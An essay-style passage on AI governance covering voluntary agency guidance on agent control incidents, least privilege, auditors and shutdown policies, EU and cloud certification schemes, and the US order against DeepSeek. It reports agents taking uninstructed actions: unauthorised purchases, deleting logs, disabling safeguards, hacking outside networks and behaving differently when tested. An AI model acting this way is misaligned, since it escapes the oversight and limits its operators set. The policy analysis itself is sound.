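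The ten practices are voluntary and cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. Many come from ordinary cybersecurity, and the document refers throughout to NIST's existing framework, but the kind of incident it addresses is new.

NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These must set the limits of the task or keep the agent under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

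Suppose a company asks an agent to compare three suppliers' prices, and the agent places an order without permission. If nobody told it to buy anything, this may be a control incident, since the authors list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. If a supplier hid an instruction to buy on its website, the cause is prompt injection, and the authors do not count the order as a control incident. For the same reason, they would have to exclude the malicious insider example in the May guidance, because the agent deleted the firewall logs on an adversary's instructions.

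The authors contrast this definition with the one for a cybersecurity incident in US law, which mainly covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates from an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without instructions. But an agent that moves a robot arm in an unauthorised way may cause a control incident without endangering any information. An agent that treats job applicants unfairly while following its instructions causes neither kind of incident, and such unfair treatment is one of the harms that security guidance tends to omit.

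A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Including near-misses lets a company learn from them before anyone gets hurt, but the company must also investigate events that ended well and that it might prefer not to revisit.

The words "significant" and "implicit" in the definition leave room for dispute. The paper recommends that each organisation establish its own criteria and severity scores for what is significant, and lists severity scoring among the areas for future work. The definition also covers implicit policies as well as explicit ones. A developer that asks an agent to repair a program has probably never told it not to email strangers for help. Most people would say that the agent should have known, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting the event could argue that it had no policy on the matter.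 The organisation that ran the agent thus makes the first decision about whether an incident happened.

When the NSA announced the practices, it defined control incidents more briefly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026). This version is easier to understand but not quite the same. If an agent disables a safeguard during an internal test and an engineer notices before anything else happens, the event can meet the full definition, but under the shorter one the company could say there was no real-world impact. A company that adopts the practices would do better to copy the definition from the document itself.

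The NSA also encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, and called them particularly crucial for people who protect national security systems at the Pentagon and its contractors. The NSA can issue binding directives for those systems, but it published these practices as an information sheet. A contractor could still reasonably wonder whether a later directive or contract will refer to the practices.

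### Auditors, shutdowns and pauses

Some of the October practices concern who makes decisions inside an AI company and who checks those decisions. These are questions of corporate governance more than computer security, and the agencies had rarely given AI developers guidance on them before.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to work with independent external auditors and evaluators. According to Johnson, the auditors would assess a company's controls and its monitoring of agents during tests. Their independence matters because the company's own staff may have designed those controls, and colleagues of those staff may be waiting for the tests to finish so they can release the model.

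Some critics, Johnson reports, think that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much for this work on a few obscure nonprofits and private research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research. They ask why the companies don't hire established cybersecurity or incident response firms. The critics have a point about investigations, since those firms have long experience of reconstructing what an intruder did and when. But investigators of a control incident often have to explain why a model did something nobody asked for, and a firm used to tracking human hackers may know little about that. A company could use both kinds of auditor.

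Neither kind is fully independent if the developer chooses the auditor, decides what it may see and can end the contract. Financial auditors have the same problem with the companies that pay them, and governments have responded with licensing rules and legal duties. A voluntary document can't create such duties and can only make a company without an outside auditor look careless.

The agencies also encourage companies to write shutdown policies, which set out when to take a model offline or stop a test. The main benefit is that the company decides in advance. An engineer who sees an agent behaving strangely may hesitate to stop an expensive training run over what could be a false alarm, and a written policy gives the engineer a rule to point to. It also lets an auditor check whether the company stopped a test when its own conditions were met.

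Johnson reports that senior executives should be involved in the decision to pause or restart a project, and that they should decide only after staff have informed them of the risks. This makes it harder for executives to claim later that they didn't know about the risks. It also means that the people responsible for the company's revenue decide when work resumes, and they may be more eager to restart than the engineers who saw the incident. Requiring staff to explain the risks first reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because executives can overrule a warning.

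The last three practices for companies are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Because reporting is voluntary, a developer that reports candidly may attract bad publicity that a silent competitor could avoid, at least until someone outside the company notices the damage.

### Following one piece of advice

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program should have only the access it needs for its task. In their guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners call strict adherence to this principle critical for AI agents, and illustrate the danger of neglecting it with an agent that handles purchasing. To save time, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. Through the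 agent, the attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

For example, a water company might read this guidance and want to use an agent to check its suppliers' invoices. The table shows how the agencies' advice might reach the company and its auditor.

| Step | What it might contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Limit an agent's privileges to the minimum required for its task (ASD's ACSC) | Documented |
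| The water company's policy | The agent may read invoices and orders and prepare payments. It may not approve payments or change contracts. A named manager reviews its permissions every three months. | Hypothetical |
| Contract with the agent's supplier | The product must work without administrator access. The supplier must give 30 days' notice before an update that needs new permissions. | Hypothetical |
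| General audit question | Does the organisation apply the principle of least privilege? (ANSSI) | Documented, as a question for self-assessment |
| Specific audit question | Which permissions did the agent have on 1 March, which task required each one, and who approved it? | Hypothetical |

The guidance does not define "required", so the water company has to decide what it means. Someone there may object that the agent would save more time if it could also approve small payments. The company settles the disagreement in its policy, which records the outcome.

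The company can't follow its own policy if the product works only with access to everything, so it needs the contract to pass part of the burden to the supplier. The French analysis similarly advises organisations to check their service agreements for a reversibility clause, which lets a customer take back its data and leave. This clause deals with dependence on a supplier rather than an agent's access, but the recommendation shows that agencies expect their advice to affect contracts.

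The final step gives the advice some force. Almost any manager can answer yes to the general question about least privilege, but answering the specific question requires records. If a company has kept none, its auditor will report the gap, and the company faces consequences for ignoring the advice if a regulator or an important customer reads that report.

Even a real contract with these clauses would not prove that the joint guidance had changed anything. Security specialists have recommended least privilege since the 1970s, and the water company could have taken the principle from a textbook or an older standard. The evidence would be stronger if the company had given earlier agents wide access and restricted them after reading the guidance.

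### Evidence on uptake

It is much easier to find out who signed the May guidance than who follows it, because the Five Eyes agencies don't ask organisations to register when they adopt it or to report how they apply it. A list of 19 co-signing agencies shows that governments agree with a document, but not that any company has changed its practices.

Attendance at an event is also a poor measure of whether developers follow guidance. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, discusses their current practices and the gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to incidents. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The participants chose to come, so they were probably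 more interested in the subject than most companies, and their discussion can't show what share of developers follow any recommendation. The workshop also took place five months before the October practices, so it can't show their effect.

NIST's areas for future work include clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, better monitoring, and better sharing of information about incidents. NIST also plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. These plans suggest that in the spring of 2026 there was not yet an established way for companies to handle AI incidents.

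The summer's incidents provide more direct evidence about companies' conduct. Johnson reports that cybersecurity experts said the companies' testing environments had lacked technical controls and outside monitoring of the models' access. The Five Eyes agencies had recommended limiting and monitoring agents' access only weeks or months earlier. This suggests that the May guidance had little effect on the companies, but does not prove it, because the agencies wrote the guidance largely for organisations that use agents in their everyday work, and a large company may need more than one summer to change how it tests models.

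Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because the volume of data is too large for researchers to review. According to Johnson, the October practices caution against relying only on AI for this. That advice departs from what the industry was doing, so it is a good case for studying whether companies follow the guidance. If developers add human reviewers or outside monitors over the next year, the guidance may have contributed.

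It would be only partly responsible, however, because developers also face pressure to improve their monitoring from the companies their models hacked, from Congress and from their own alarmed researchers. Comparing developers that sell to the Pentagon with competitors that had similarly embarrassing incidents but don't sell to it would help separate these causes.

Lawyers have at least helped to spread the May guidance. The international law firm A&O Shearman published a summary, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), less than three weeks after the guidance appeared. Law firms' attention matters more than an ordinary reader's because they write contracts and advise company boards. But they summarise many documents, and their clients don't follow all of them.

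### Is the guidance too general?

A sceptic can say that documents like these are too vague to change what anyone does. The May guidance contains more than a hundred recommended practices and mostly doesn't rank them. Some are precise, such as preventing agents from changing their own privileges. Others, such as upskilling the organisation "to build AI literacy", could be made about almost any technology. A company can pick the practices it already follows, ignore the expensive ones and say its approach reflects the guidance.

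The agencies' most important recommendation, that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks, has the same weakness because each organisation assesses the risks of its own tasks. A hospital can classify scheduling operations as low-risk because it believes no patient's treatment depends on the exact hour, even though an agent could postpone an urgent operation. The agencies also describe their material as "of a general nature" and tell readers to seek independent advice on important matters, which gives companies an easy excuse not to follow the recommendation.

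The usual reply is that guidance has to be general because it can't account for every reader's circumstances. A small accounting firm and a nuclear power station, for example, shouldn't give agents the same permissions. Auditors and buyers know what an organisation does, so they can turn a principle into a question with a clear answer, as the water company's auditor did. The May guidance partly anticipates this by suggesting that vendors and operators consult the advice for developers when they choose agents. Governments can also turn general advice into a formal standard, as the UK has tried to do with its code of practice for AI security.

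This reply is convincing for large customers, which have the lawyers, security staff and money to influence a supplier. It is weaker for a dentist who buys an AI receptionist online and accepts the standard terms. Small customers benefit only if large ones persuade the supplier to change its product for everybody. The reply also implies that auditors share the power to make rules. The agencies have supplied the principle of least privilege and the authority of their names, but if an auditor decides what the principle means in practice, the auditor has written much of the rule, and two auditors may write different ones.

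By the four-part test, the agencies are not yet de facto regulators of AI agents through their joint guidance alone. The guidance meets two parts of the test, since most of the agencies have no legal mandate over the conduct it covers and some of the recommendations are concrete enough to check. But there is no good evidence that companies have changed because of the guidance, or that those that ignored it have faced consequences. A few purchasing contracts that quote the guidance would begin to provide that evidence.

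The October practices are also harder for customers to check, because they concern what happens before there is a product to buy. A bank can refuse an agent that requires too much access to its accounts, but it can't see that an earlier version of the model ignored its instructions during training, or that an executive restarted the training the next day. Outsiders depend on the developer to tell them or to let an auditor in, apart from what officials learn by testing models under Executive Order 14409. Large customers could change this by asking to see the auditor's report before they sign a contract.

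## Standards and certification

Any supplier can claim to follow the joint guidance, and the agencies haven't said what would count as proof. Standards and certificates give buyers a way to check such claims. They also give whoever writes the criteria more lasting influence than advice does, because suppliers have to produce evidence that meets them.

### From advice to evidence

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements precisely enough for other people to check them. If a standard limits an AI agent's access, for example, a ministry can cite that requirement by number in a contract and point to the breach if the supplier's product requires access to everything. A court can also use a standard as evidence of reasonable care, much as the people who sued Equifax used an official warning.

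A certificate is an independent body's formal statement that a product, service or organisation meets a standard. An attestation is an auditor's opinion on what a company says about its own controls, usually with a long report attached. The buyer needs to read that report because an auditor can approve the company's description overall and still note that former employees could log in for weeks after leaving.

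Lawmakers often create a presumption of conformity by imposing a broad duty, such as "appropriate" security, and then naming standards or certificates that count as meeting it. A company that uses one of them doesn't need to argue about what "appropriate" means, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. The standards remain voluntary because other companies can still comply by making their own case, but most companies' lawyers will prefer to use the standards.

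### The British code that became a European standard

The guidelines that the NCSC and CISA published in November 2023 have already gone through most of this process. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, based a draft code on them and consulted on it between May and August 2024. According to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents were not a random sample, but the figures suggest little organised opposition.

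The voluntary code appeared on 31 January 2025. It divides responsibility among three main groups. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system, system operators deploy it, and data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. A bank that adapts a model for its own call centre is both a developer and an operator. A company that resells models without developing or deploying them probably falls outside the code.

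| Principle | Mainly responsible | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of threats | All three groups | Train staff in AI security according to their role |
| 2. Design for security | Developers, operators | Give the system only the permissions it needs |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | Tell operators about threats the developer can't resolve |
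| 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | Support human oversight with technical measures |
| 5. Identify and protect assets | All three groups | Keep a full inventory of assets and their connections |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | Separate development from other environments |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | All three groups | Re-run evaluations on released models before using them |
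| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | Record where public training data came from |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | Test security before release |
| 10. Communicate with users | Mostly operators | Tell users how the system uses and stores their data |
| 11. Maintain updates | Developers, operators | Provide security updates where possible |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | Log what the system and its users do |
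| 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators | Delete data securely when retiring a system |

DSIT added the thirteenth principle after the consultation, according to the UK government's summary of the responses. All the examples in the table use "shall", which marks a requirement, whereas "should" marks a recommendation. The code is voluntary, so its requirements bind only organisations that claim to follow it. Some of the more expensive measures, including the use of independent security testers, are only recommendations.

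The UK government intended from the start for the code to become an international standard. According to its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the government planned, in close collaboration with the NCSC, to submit the text to ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies, governments and universities. It also commissioned the security architect John Sotiropoulos to write an implementation guide, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft.

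ETSI (2025) published the result in April 2025 as TS 104 223, a technical specification that divides the 13 principles into 72 items an organisation can track. An ETSI technical committee can approve a specification by itself, but a European Standard also needs the support of national standards bodies, whose approval procedure ran from September to December. The resulting standard was EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

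The text changed very little between the British code and the European Standard. The requirement to limit an AI system's permissions is almost word for word the same in both. Both also contain the same apparent error, defining "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, when the drafters presumably meant those who are affected without using the system themselves. The main additions for European readers are notes on how the standard's developers and operators correspond to roles in the EU's AI Act.

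techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), an article from the British technology trade association, reported in January 2026 that the UK would soon update its code to match. In May the government's web page still recorded no change since the original publication. This delay matters less than the state of the testing method. A companion specification, TS 104 216, is supposed to explain how to assess an AI system against the standard, but ETSI was still developing it in January, techUK reported. Without a shared method, two assessors could look at the same system and disagree about whether it passes.

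In its slides *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the NCSC described itself as "not a policy department or a regulator". Still, its advice is now the foundation of a European Standard with requirements that outsiders can check. There is little evidence so far that companies have changed their conduct because of the standard or faced consequences for ignoring it.

However, EN 304 223 can spread through supply chains. It requires developers and operators to investigate their outside providers, and recommends that they make sure those providers follow the standard too. If a large bank adopts the standard and follows this recommendation, its AI supplier will have to comply or risk losing the bank's business.

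### Article 15 and the missing standards

A European Standard creates a presumption of conformity with EU law only if it is a harmonised standard, meaning that the European Commission requested it and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk AI systems, so a company cannot claim this presumption just by following EN 304 223, which a different body, ETSI, wrote.

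Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to give high-risk systems an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their life. For software that ranks job applicants, accuracy means how often the ranking is right, by the measure the provider has declared in its instructions. Robustness means how well the software copes with errors and unusual situations, such as a CV in an odd format. Cybersecurity means how well it resists people who try to manipulate it, such as an applicant who hides instructions to the model in white text on a white page.

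Article 15 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, lists the AI-specific attacks that providers must address where appropriate: poisoned training data, poisoned components from other suppliers, inputs that cause the model to make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article sets no numerical limits, so a provider can't learn from the law how many manipulated CVs, for example, its software may misclassify. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal shortcomings in these provisions and observed that researchers had paid them little attention.

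Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but they are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, and the two bodies missed both dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one finished harmonised standard, on quality management. The others were still in development. The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

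By October, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

The drafting of standards also raises a question of legitimacy, because the experts on standards committees often work for companies that will have to comply. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

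### Two shortcuts through cybersecurity law

A provider doesn't have to wait for standards from CEN and CENELEC to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42* sets out two other routes, one of which is a certificate or formal statement of conformity under an official EU cybersecurity scheme. The system is presumed to comply only with the requirements the certificate or statement covers. If an evaluator examined how a system stores passwords but not how it handles poisoned data, the provider still has to show that it has dealt with the latter.

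ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafts certification schemes at the European Commission's request, with help from national agencies and industry. The Commission decides whether to adopt them, and laboratories and certification bodies in the member states examine the products. ENISA can therefore shape what a certificate covers, but it can't make a scheme law or fail a product. The first scheme, which the Commission adopted in 2024, was designed for products such as smartcards and firewalls. A laboratory would have to adapt it heavily to judge whether someone had tampered with a language model's training data.

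The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment that also postponed the high-risk duties, created a second, newer shortcut by adding a paragraph on the Cyber Resilience Act. That act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", from smart cameras to installed software, and most of its duties apply from December 2027. If the recruitment software runs on an employer's own computers, its maker will usually have to comply with both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act.

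Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats a product covered by both that act and the AI Act as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions, so that companies don't have to prove the same thing twice. As the compliance firm Prighter reproduces the conditions, the product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must also meet them, and the manufacturer's declaration must demonstrate the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) argues that this gives technical content to the AI Act's open-ended term "cybersecurity", but stresses that accuracy and robustness remain separate duties.

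The company normally follows the AI Act's conformity assessment procedure, which for recruitment software means assessing its own compliance. Certain products whose security matters to many other systems are an exception. If the AI Act would let their makers rely on internal checks alone, the stricter procedures of the Cyber Resilience Act apply to the cybersecurity part.

This arrangement saves paperwork, but the evidence may come from people who know conventional cybersecurity better than machine learning. One of the AI Act's recitals, available on the AI Act Service Desk, addresses this risk by saying that a risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider attempts to interfere with an AI system in particular. Recitals explain a law but create no duties, so much depends on the new technical standards. ETSI began the approval process for 17 of them in August 2026 (Poireault,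 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The first European standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

The second shortcut is also of limited use for the most familiar AI services. The Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover software that a supplier runs on its own servers and customers reach through a browser. A hosted chatbot must instead meet rules that governments originally wrote for cloud computing.

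### The cloud schemes

C5, the catalogue behind Germany's rule on patient data in the cloud, is mainly for cloud providers, their auditors and their customers, according to the BSI's *Cloud computing C5 criteria catalogue*. Independent auditors, rather than the BSI, examine the providers and issue one of two types of attestation. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. German healthcare has required Type 2 since July 2025, according to the auditing firm Rödl & Partner (2025).

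The BSI published a new version, C5:2026, in April. Digital Policy Alert reports that it has 168 criteria in 17 areas, including new criteria on supply chains, encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and separating customers' data. Auditors must use it for engagements that begin on or after 1 June 2027. The new version contains a German interpretation of the planned EU certification scheme for cloud services, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*. This should make it easier for providers to reuse their C5 evidence if the EU scheme takes effect.

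In 2021 the BSI added AIC4, a catalogue for cloud services that use machine learning. A provider must first meet the C5 criteria. The auditor then examines how the provider handles robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, explainability and bias. AIC4 comes closer to assessing the model itself than the other cloud schemes do, but the BSI wrote it before ChatGPT was released, and providers don't need it to sell AI services in Germany.

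SecNumCloud is ANSSI's scheme for cloud services that handle sensitive data. An evaluator approved by ANSSI audits the provider's security, including its encryption, access controls, staff procedures and separation of customers. ANSSI then decides whether to grant a "qualification", which lasts up to three years, with regular checks during that time. The scheme also includes rules on ownership and foreign jurisdiction. ANSSI has more direct control over SecNumCloud than the BSI has over C5, because ANSSI both writes the requirements and makes the final decision.

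The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's purchasing agency, runs the American programme, FedRAMP, for cloud services used by federal agencies. Its security controls come largely from NIST. Services qualify at a low, moderate or high level, depending on the damage a breach could do. The White House budget office requires agencies to use FedRAMP, although nine agencies told GAO that they were using cloud services FedRAMP had not authorised. Neither CISA nor the NSA decides which services pass, so the GSA controls the most important approval process for hosted AI in the United States.

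In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began fast-tracking chatbots and similar services for federal employees. To qualify, a provider must offer features such as central management of user accounts, keep customer data separate, sell through a GSA contract, and be able to meet the requirements within two months. It must also show demand from at least five large agencies or have a recommendation from the government's chief information officers. GSA (2025) also dropped the rule that a new AI service needed an agency sponsor to enter the process.

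### Selling a hosted model to three governments

Suppose a firm runs a language model on its own servers and wants to sell access to it to a ministry in Berlin, another in Paris and a federal department in Washington. Officials would use it to summarise letters from the public and draft replies, so it would handle personal data.

| | Germany | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | C5 attestation, plus AIC4 if the ministry asks for it | SecNumCloud, if the data are sensitive enough | FedRAMP, then the department's own authorisation |
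| Who examines the service | Independent auditor | Evaluator approved by ANSSI, then ANSSI | FedRAMP, with assessment materials from the provider |
| Main evidence | Description of the service and records of controls working over several months | Documents, inspections and security tests | Security indicators, many of them checked automatically |
| Likely time | The audit period plus preparation | Usually more than a year | Two-month target for priority services, but longer in practice |
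| Cost | Negotiated with the auditor | Negotiated with the evaluator, plus any restructuring | $300,000 to $3.7 million under the older process |

The American cost figures come from a survey of 13 cloud providers. Security Boulevard (2024) reported that the providers spent $12.4 million in total on their first authorisations, an average of just under $1 million each. The range is more useful than the average because a small add-on can inherit many controls from the cloud it runs on. GAO also warned that reliable cost data were scarce and that organisations had calculated their estimates differently. All these figures predate FedRAMP 20x, the faster process that AI services now use.

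ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on FedRAMP's priority list, and OpenAI planned to get the low-level authorisation by early November 2025. At the end of December, GSA expected to complete the first three such authorisations in January. OpenAI (2026) announced in late April that ChatGPT Enterprise and the company's developer platform had reached the moderate level, about eight months after the fast track opened. A smaller firm without OpenAI's staff or government supporters would probably need longer.

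The firm could reuse much of its work, because all three governments want to know who can log in, how the firm encrypts data and what happens after a breach. But the firm would still have to present its answers in three formats to three sets of examiners, and passing in one country would not count in another.

After all this, the ministries would know a lot about the servers but little about the model. The model might invent a deadline when it summarises a tax letter, or write less helpful replies to people with foreign names. An examiner for C5, SecNumCloud or FedRAMP could still find every control in order, because the data stayed encrypted and only authorised staff saw it. FedRAMP's criteria for fast-tracking AI services don't mention accuracy.

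AIC4 is a partial exception. Its auditor would ask how the firm measures errors and bias, and whether it acts on the results. But the BSI sets no general pass mark, so a model that is wrong in 8% of cases could pass if the firm had justified a target of 10%. None of the four cloud schemes examines whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, or whether it takes actions that nobody requested.

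That division of labour is defensible. Cloud auditors are poorly placed to judge biological weapons risks, and officials can test a model's grasp of tax law on tax letters. But a busy buyer may read an approval of the service as an approval of the model. Other organisations have begun to offer assurance closer to the model. The British Standards Institution, a standards and certification body unrelated to Germany's BSI, launched schemes in October whose scope includes the performance of language models, according to Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

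### Certificates for things that keep changing

Examiners assess a product as it is during the examination, but software changes afterwards. Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, interviewed Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, whose team studied products certified under two long-established security schemes. Excluding smartcards, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities the team matched to certified products became public after certification.

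The study shows that a buyer who reads only the certificate will miss most of a product's known problems. This doesn't show that the examiners did a bad job, because a product may stay in use for ten years after an examination that took a few months, and many of its flaws are likely to surface later. The products in the study were not AI systems, but the difficulty is probably worse for AI. A developer may replace a model several times a year, and can change its behaviour overnight by editing its standing instructions, without touching the servers that the auditor inspected.

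Regulators and standards bodies have several ways of dealing with systems that change after they are assessed. A Type 2 report under C5 covers months instead of a single day, though it still describes only the past. Under the AI Act, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. FedRAMP 20x relies more on automated checks that can run continuously. ETSI (2026) went furthest in January, when it published TS 104 008, a method for continuous conformity assessment. It argued that occasional audits are "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that evolve.

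Automated checks work best for facts that a computer can look up, such as whether encryption is on or how many people have administrator accounts. A developer can also automate some tests of behaviour, for example by sending each new model the same thousand malicious emails and counting how often it obeys them. Deciding how to act on the count is harder, because without an agreed pass mark, continuous testing doesn't establish when the developer has to withdraw the model.

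FedRAMP's process for significant changes shows how governments give up some control for speed. FedRAMP says providers can make most of these changes without the government's advance approval. Its examples include adding models to an already approved AI service, provided that customer data doesn't reach new services. FedRAMP appears to class this as an "adaptive" change, the second-lowest of four categories. Under rules launched in June 2026, providers must notify the affected parties within ten business days after finishing an adaptive change. Officials could therefore be using a new model for almost two weeks before the provider has to tell them.

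A good argument for this process is that federal employees would be stuck with old models, which may be less accurate and easier to attack, if every new one needed months of review. FedRAMP (2026) wants most providers on its older path to adopt it by the end of the year so that agencies get new capabilities "without undue delay". Agencies remain responsible for the risk. But a new model can be the most important change a language service undergoes, and treating it like a replacement database makes sense only if the risk depends on where the data go.

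EN 304 223 requires operators to tell users before they update a model, but it only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test its security again. An organisation can skip this testing and still meet every requirement of the standard. ETSI also recommends that developers offer previews of new models and keep separate versions available. This may be the most useful provision for a ministry, because it could require in its contract that the old model stay available for 60 days, and use that time to test the new one on its own tax letters.

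## Government purchasing and removal orders

Certificates help officials decide which AI services they may buy, but governments also ban officials from using some products, whatever certificates the supplier holds. The clearest example is the American order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The order binds civilian agencies directly and many private companies through their contracts.

### How a government's purchases affect private companies

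An approved-product list, such as FedRAMP's list of authorised cloud services, lets an official who needs a chatbot pick one without examining every supplier. A company that isn't on the list can still try to sell to the government, but it has to find an official willing to examine it. A company removed from the list can lose many customers at once.

Contract clauses can bind companies that have no contract with the government, because the government can require a contractor to pass the clauses on. A consultancy that builds a website for a ministry may hire a smaller firm to write the search function, and that firm may rent an AI model from someone else. The ministry's contract is only with the consultancy, but its terms can bind all three companies. Officials can also change these terms quickly. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that in October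 2026 GSA issued a purchasing policy for AI that officials could use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking.

Companies without government contracts may also stop using software that the government has removed. If a bank keeps using such software and customer data later leak through it, the bank's security chief will have a hard time justifying the decision to keep it.

The case of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, provides some evidence of such copying. In September 2017 DHS ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's software, and the retailer Office Depot stopped selling it within days. But another retailer, Best Buy, had stopped shortly before the order, and newspapers had been reporting for months on Kaspersky's alleged links to Russian intelligence, so the order was only one reason for shops to act. In 2024 the Commerce Department went further and banned Kaspersky from selling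 its software to anyone in the United States.

### Binding operational directives

The Kaspersky order, a binding operational directive, gave civilian agencies 30 days to find the software, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to start removing it. Congress soon added its own ban. Kaspersky challenged both measures in court and lost.

Most directives concern how agencies maintain their systems and don't single out a supplier. A 2021 directive, for example, required agencies to fix the vulnerabilities that CISA listed in a public catalogue of flaws attackers were already exploiting. Private companies did not have to use the catalogue, but many security teams began consulting it to decide which flaws to fix first. They may have done so because it saved them work rather than because they feared a penalty.

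CISA issued Directive 26-04, which sets a three-day deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws, in June 2026, the same month as the president's executive order on advanced AI. An executive order can tell CISA what to work on, but CISA doesn't need a new order for each directive because directives get their legal force from the U.S. Code. Directive 26-04 covers flaws in all kinds of software. It requires agencies to install urgent updates to an AI service just as they would for a payroll program, and leaves them free to choose which AI model to use.

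### The order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek offers its AI models through an app and a website, which run on its own servers. It also publishes model weights that anyone can download and run elsewhere. American officials could have used a binding operational directive against DeepSeek, as they had against Kaspersky, but by then they had a law designed to exclude suppliers, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

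The procedure starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council. According to a notice on govinfo, the government's publishing site, an official from the White House budget office chairs the Council, and its members come from GSA, the intelligence director's office and the departments of homeland security, justice, defence and commerce. CISA and the NSA take part through their departments. The Council can recommend an exclusion order, which bars agencies from buying a product, or a removal order, which requires them to remove it from their systems.

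The U.S. Code's *Public Contracts* title requires the Council to summarise the risk assessment behind its recommendation, discuss less intrusive measures, and explain why they were not reasonably available. The supplier then has 30 days to submit information and arguments against the recommendation. The notice to the supplier stays confidential until there is an order. This protects the supplier's reputation if the government drops the matter, but it also prevents customers and outside experts from commenting.

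The Secretary of Homeland Security makes the final decision on orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. They may delegate the decision only to very senior officials. Agencies must comply with an order, and whoever issued it must review it at least once a year. The law does not permit an order based "solely on the fact of foreign ownership" of an otherwise qualified supplier.

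Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 against DeepSeek after reviewing the Council's recommendation, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order applies to civilian agencies but not to their national security systems. Agencies had to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately, and to remove their products from approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They also had to remove any existing DeepSeek products or request an exception.

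Press reports disagree about when DHS issued the order. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. The order printed in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, has an original release date of 24 July. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) also gives 24 July, and adds that DHS filed the notice on 19 October and that it appeared the next day. Mullin may have signed the letter some weeks before its release. The public therefore learned of the order about three months after it took effect.

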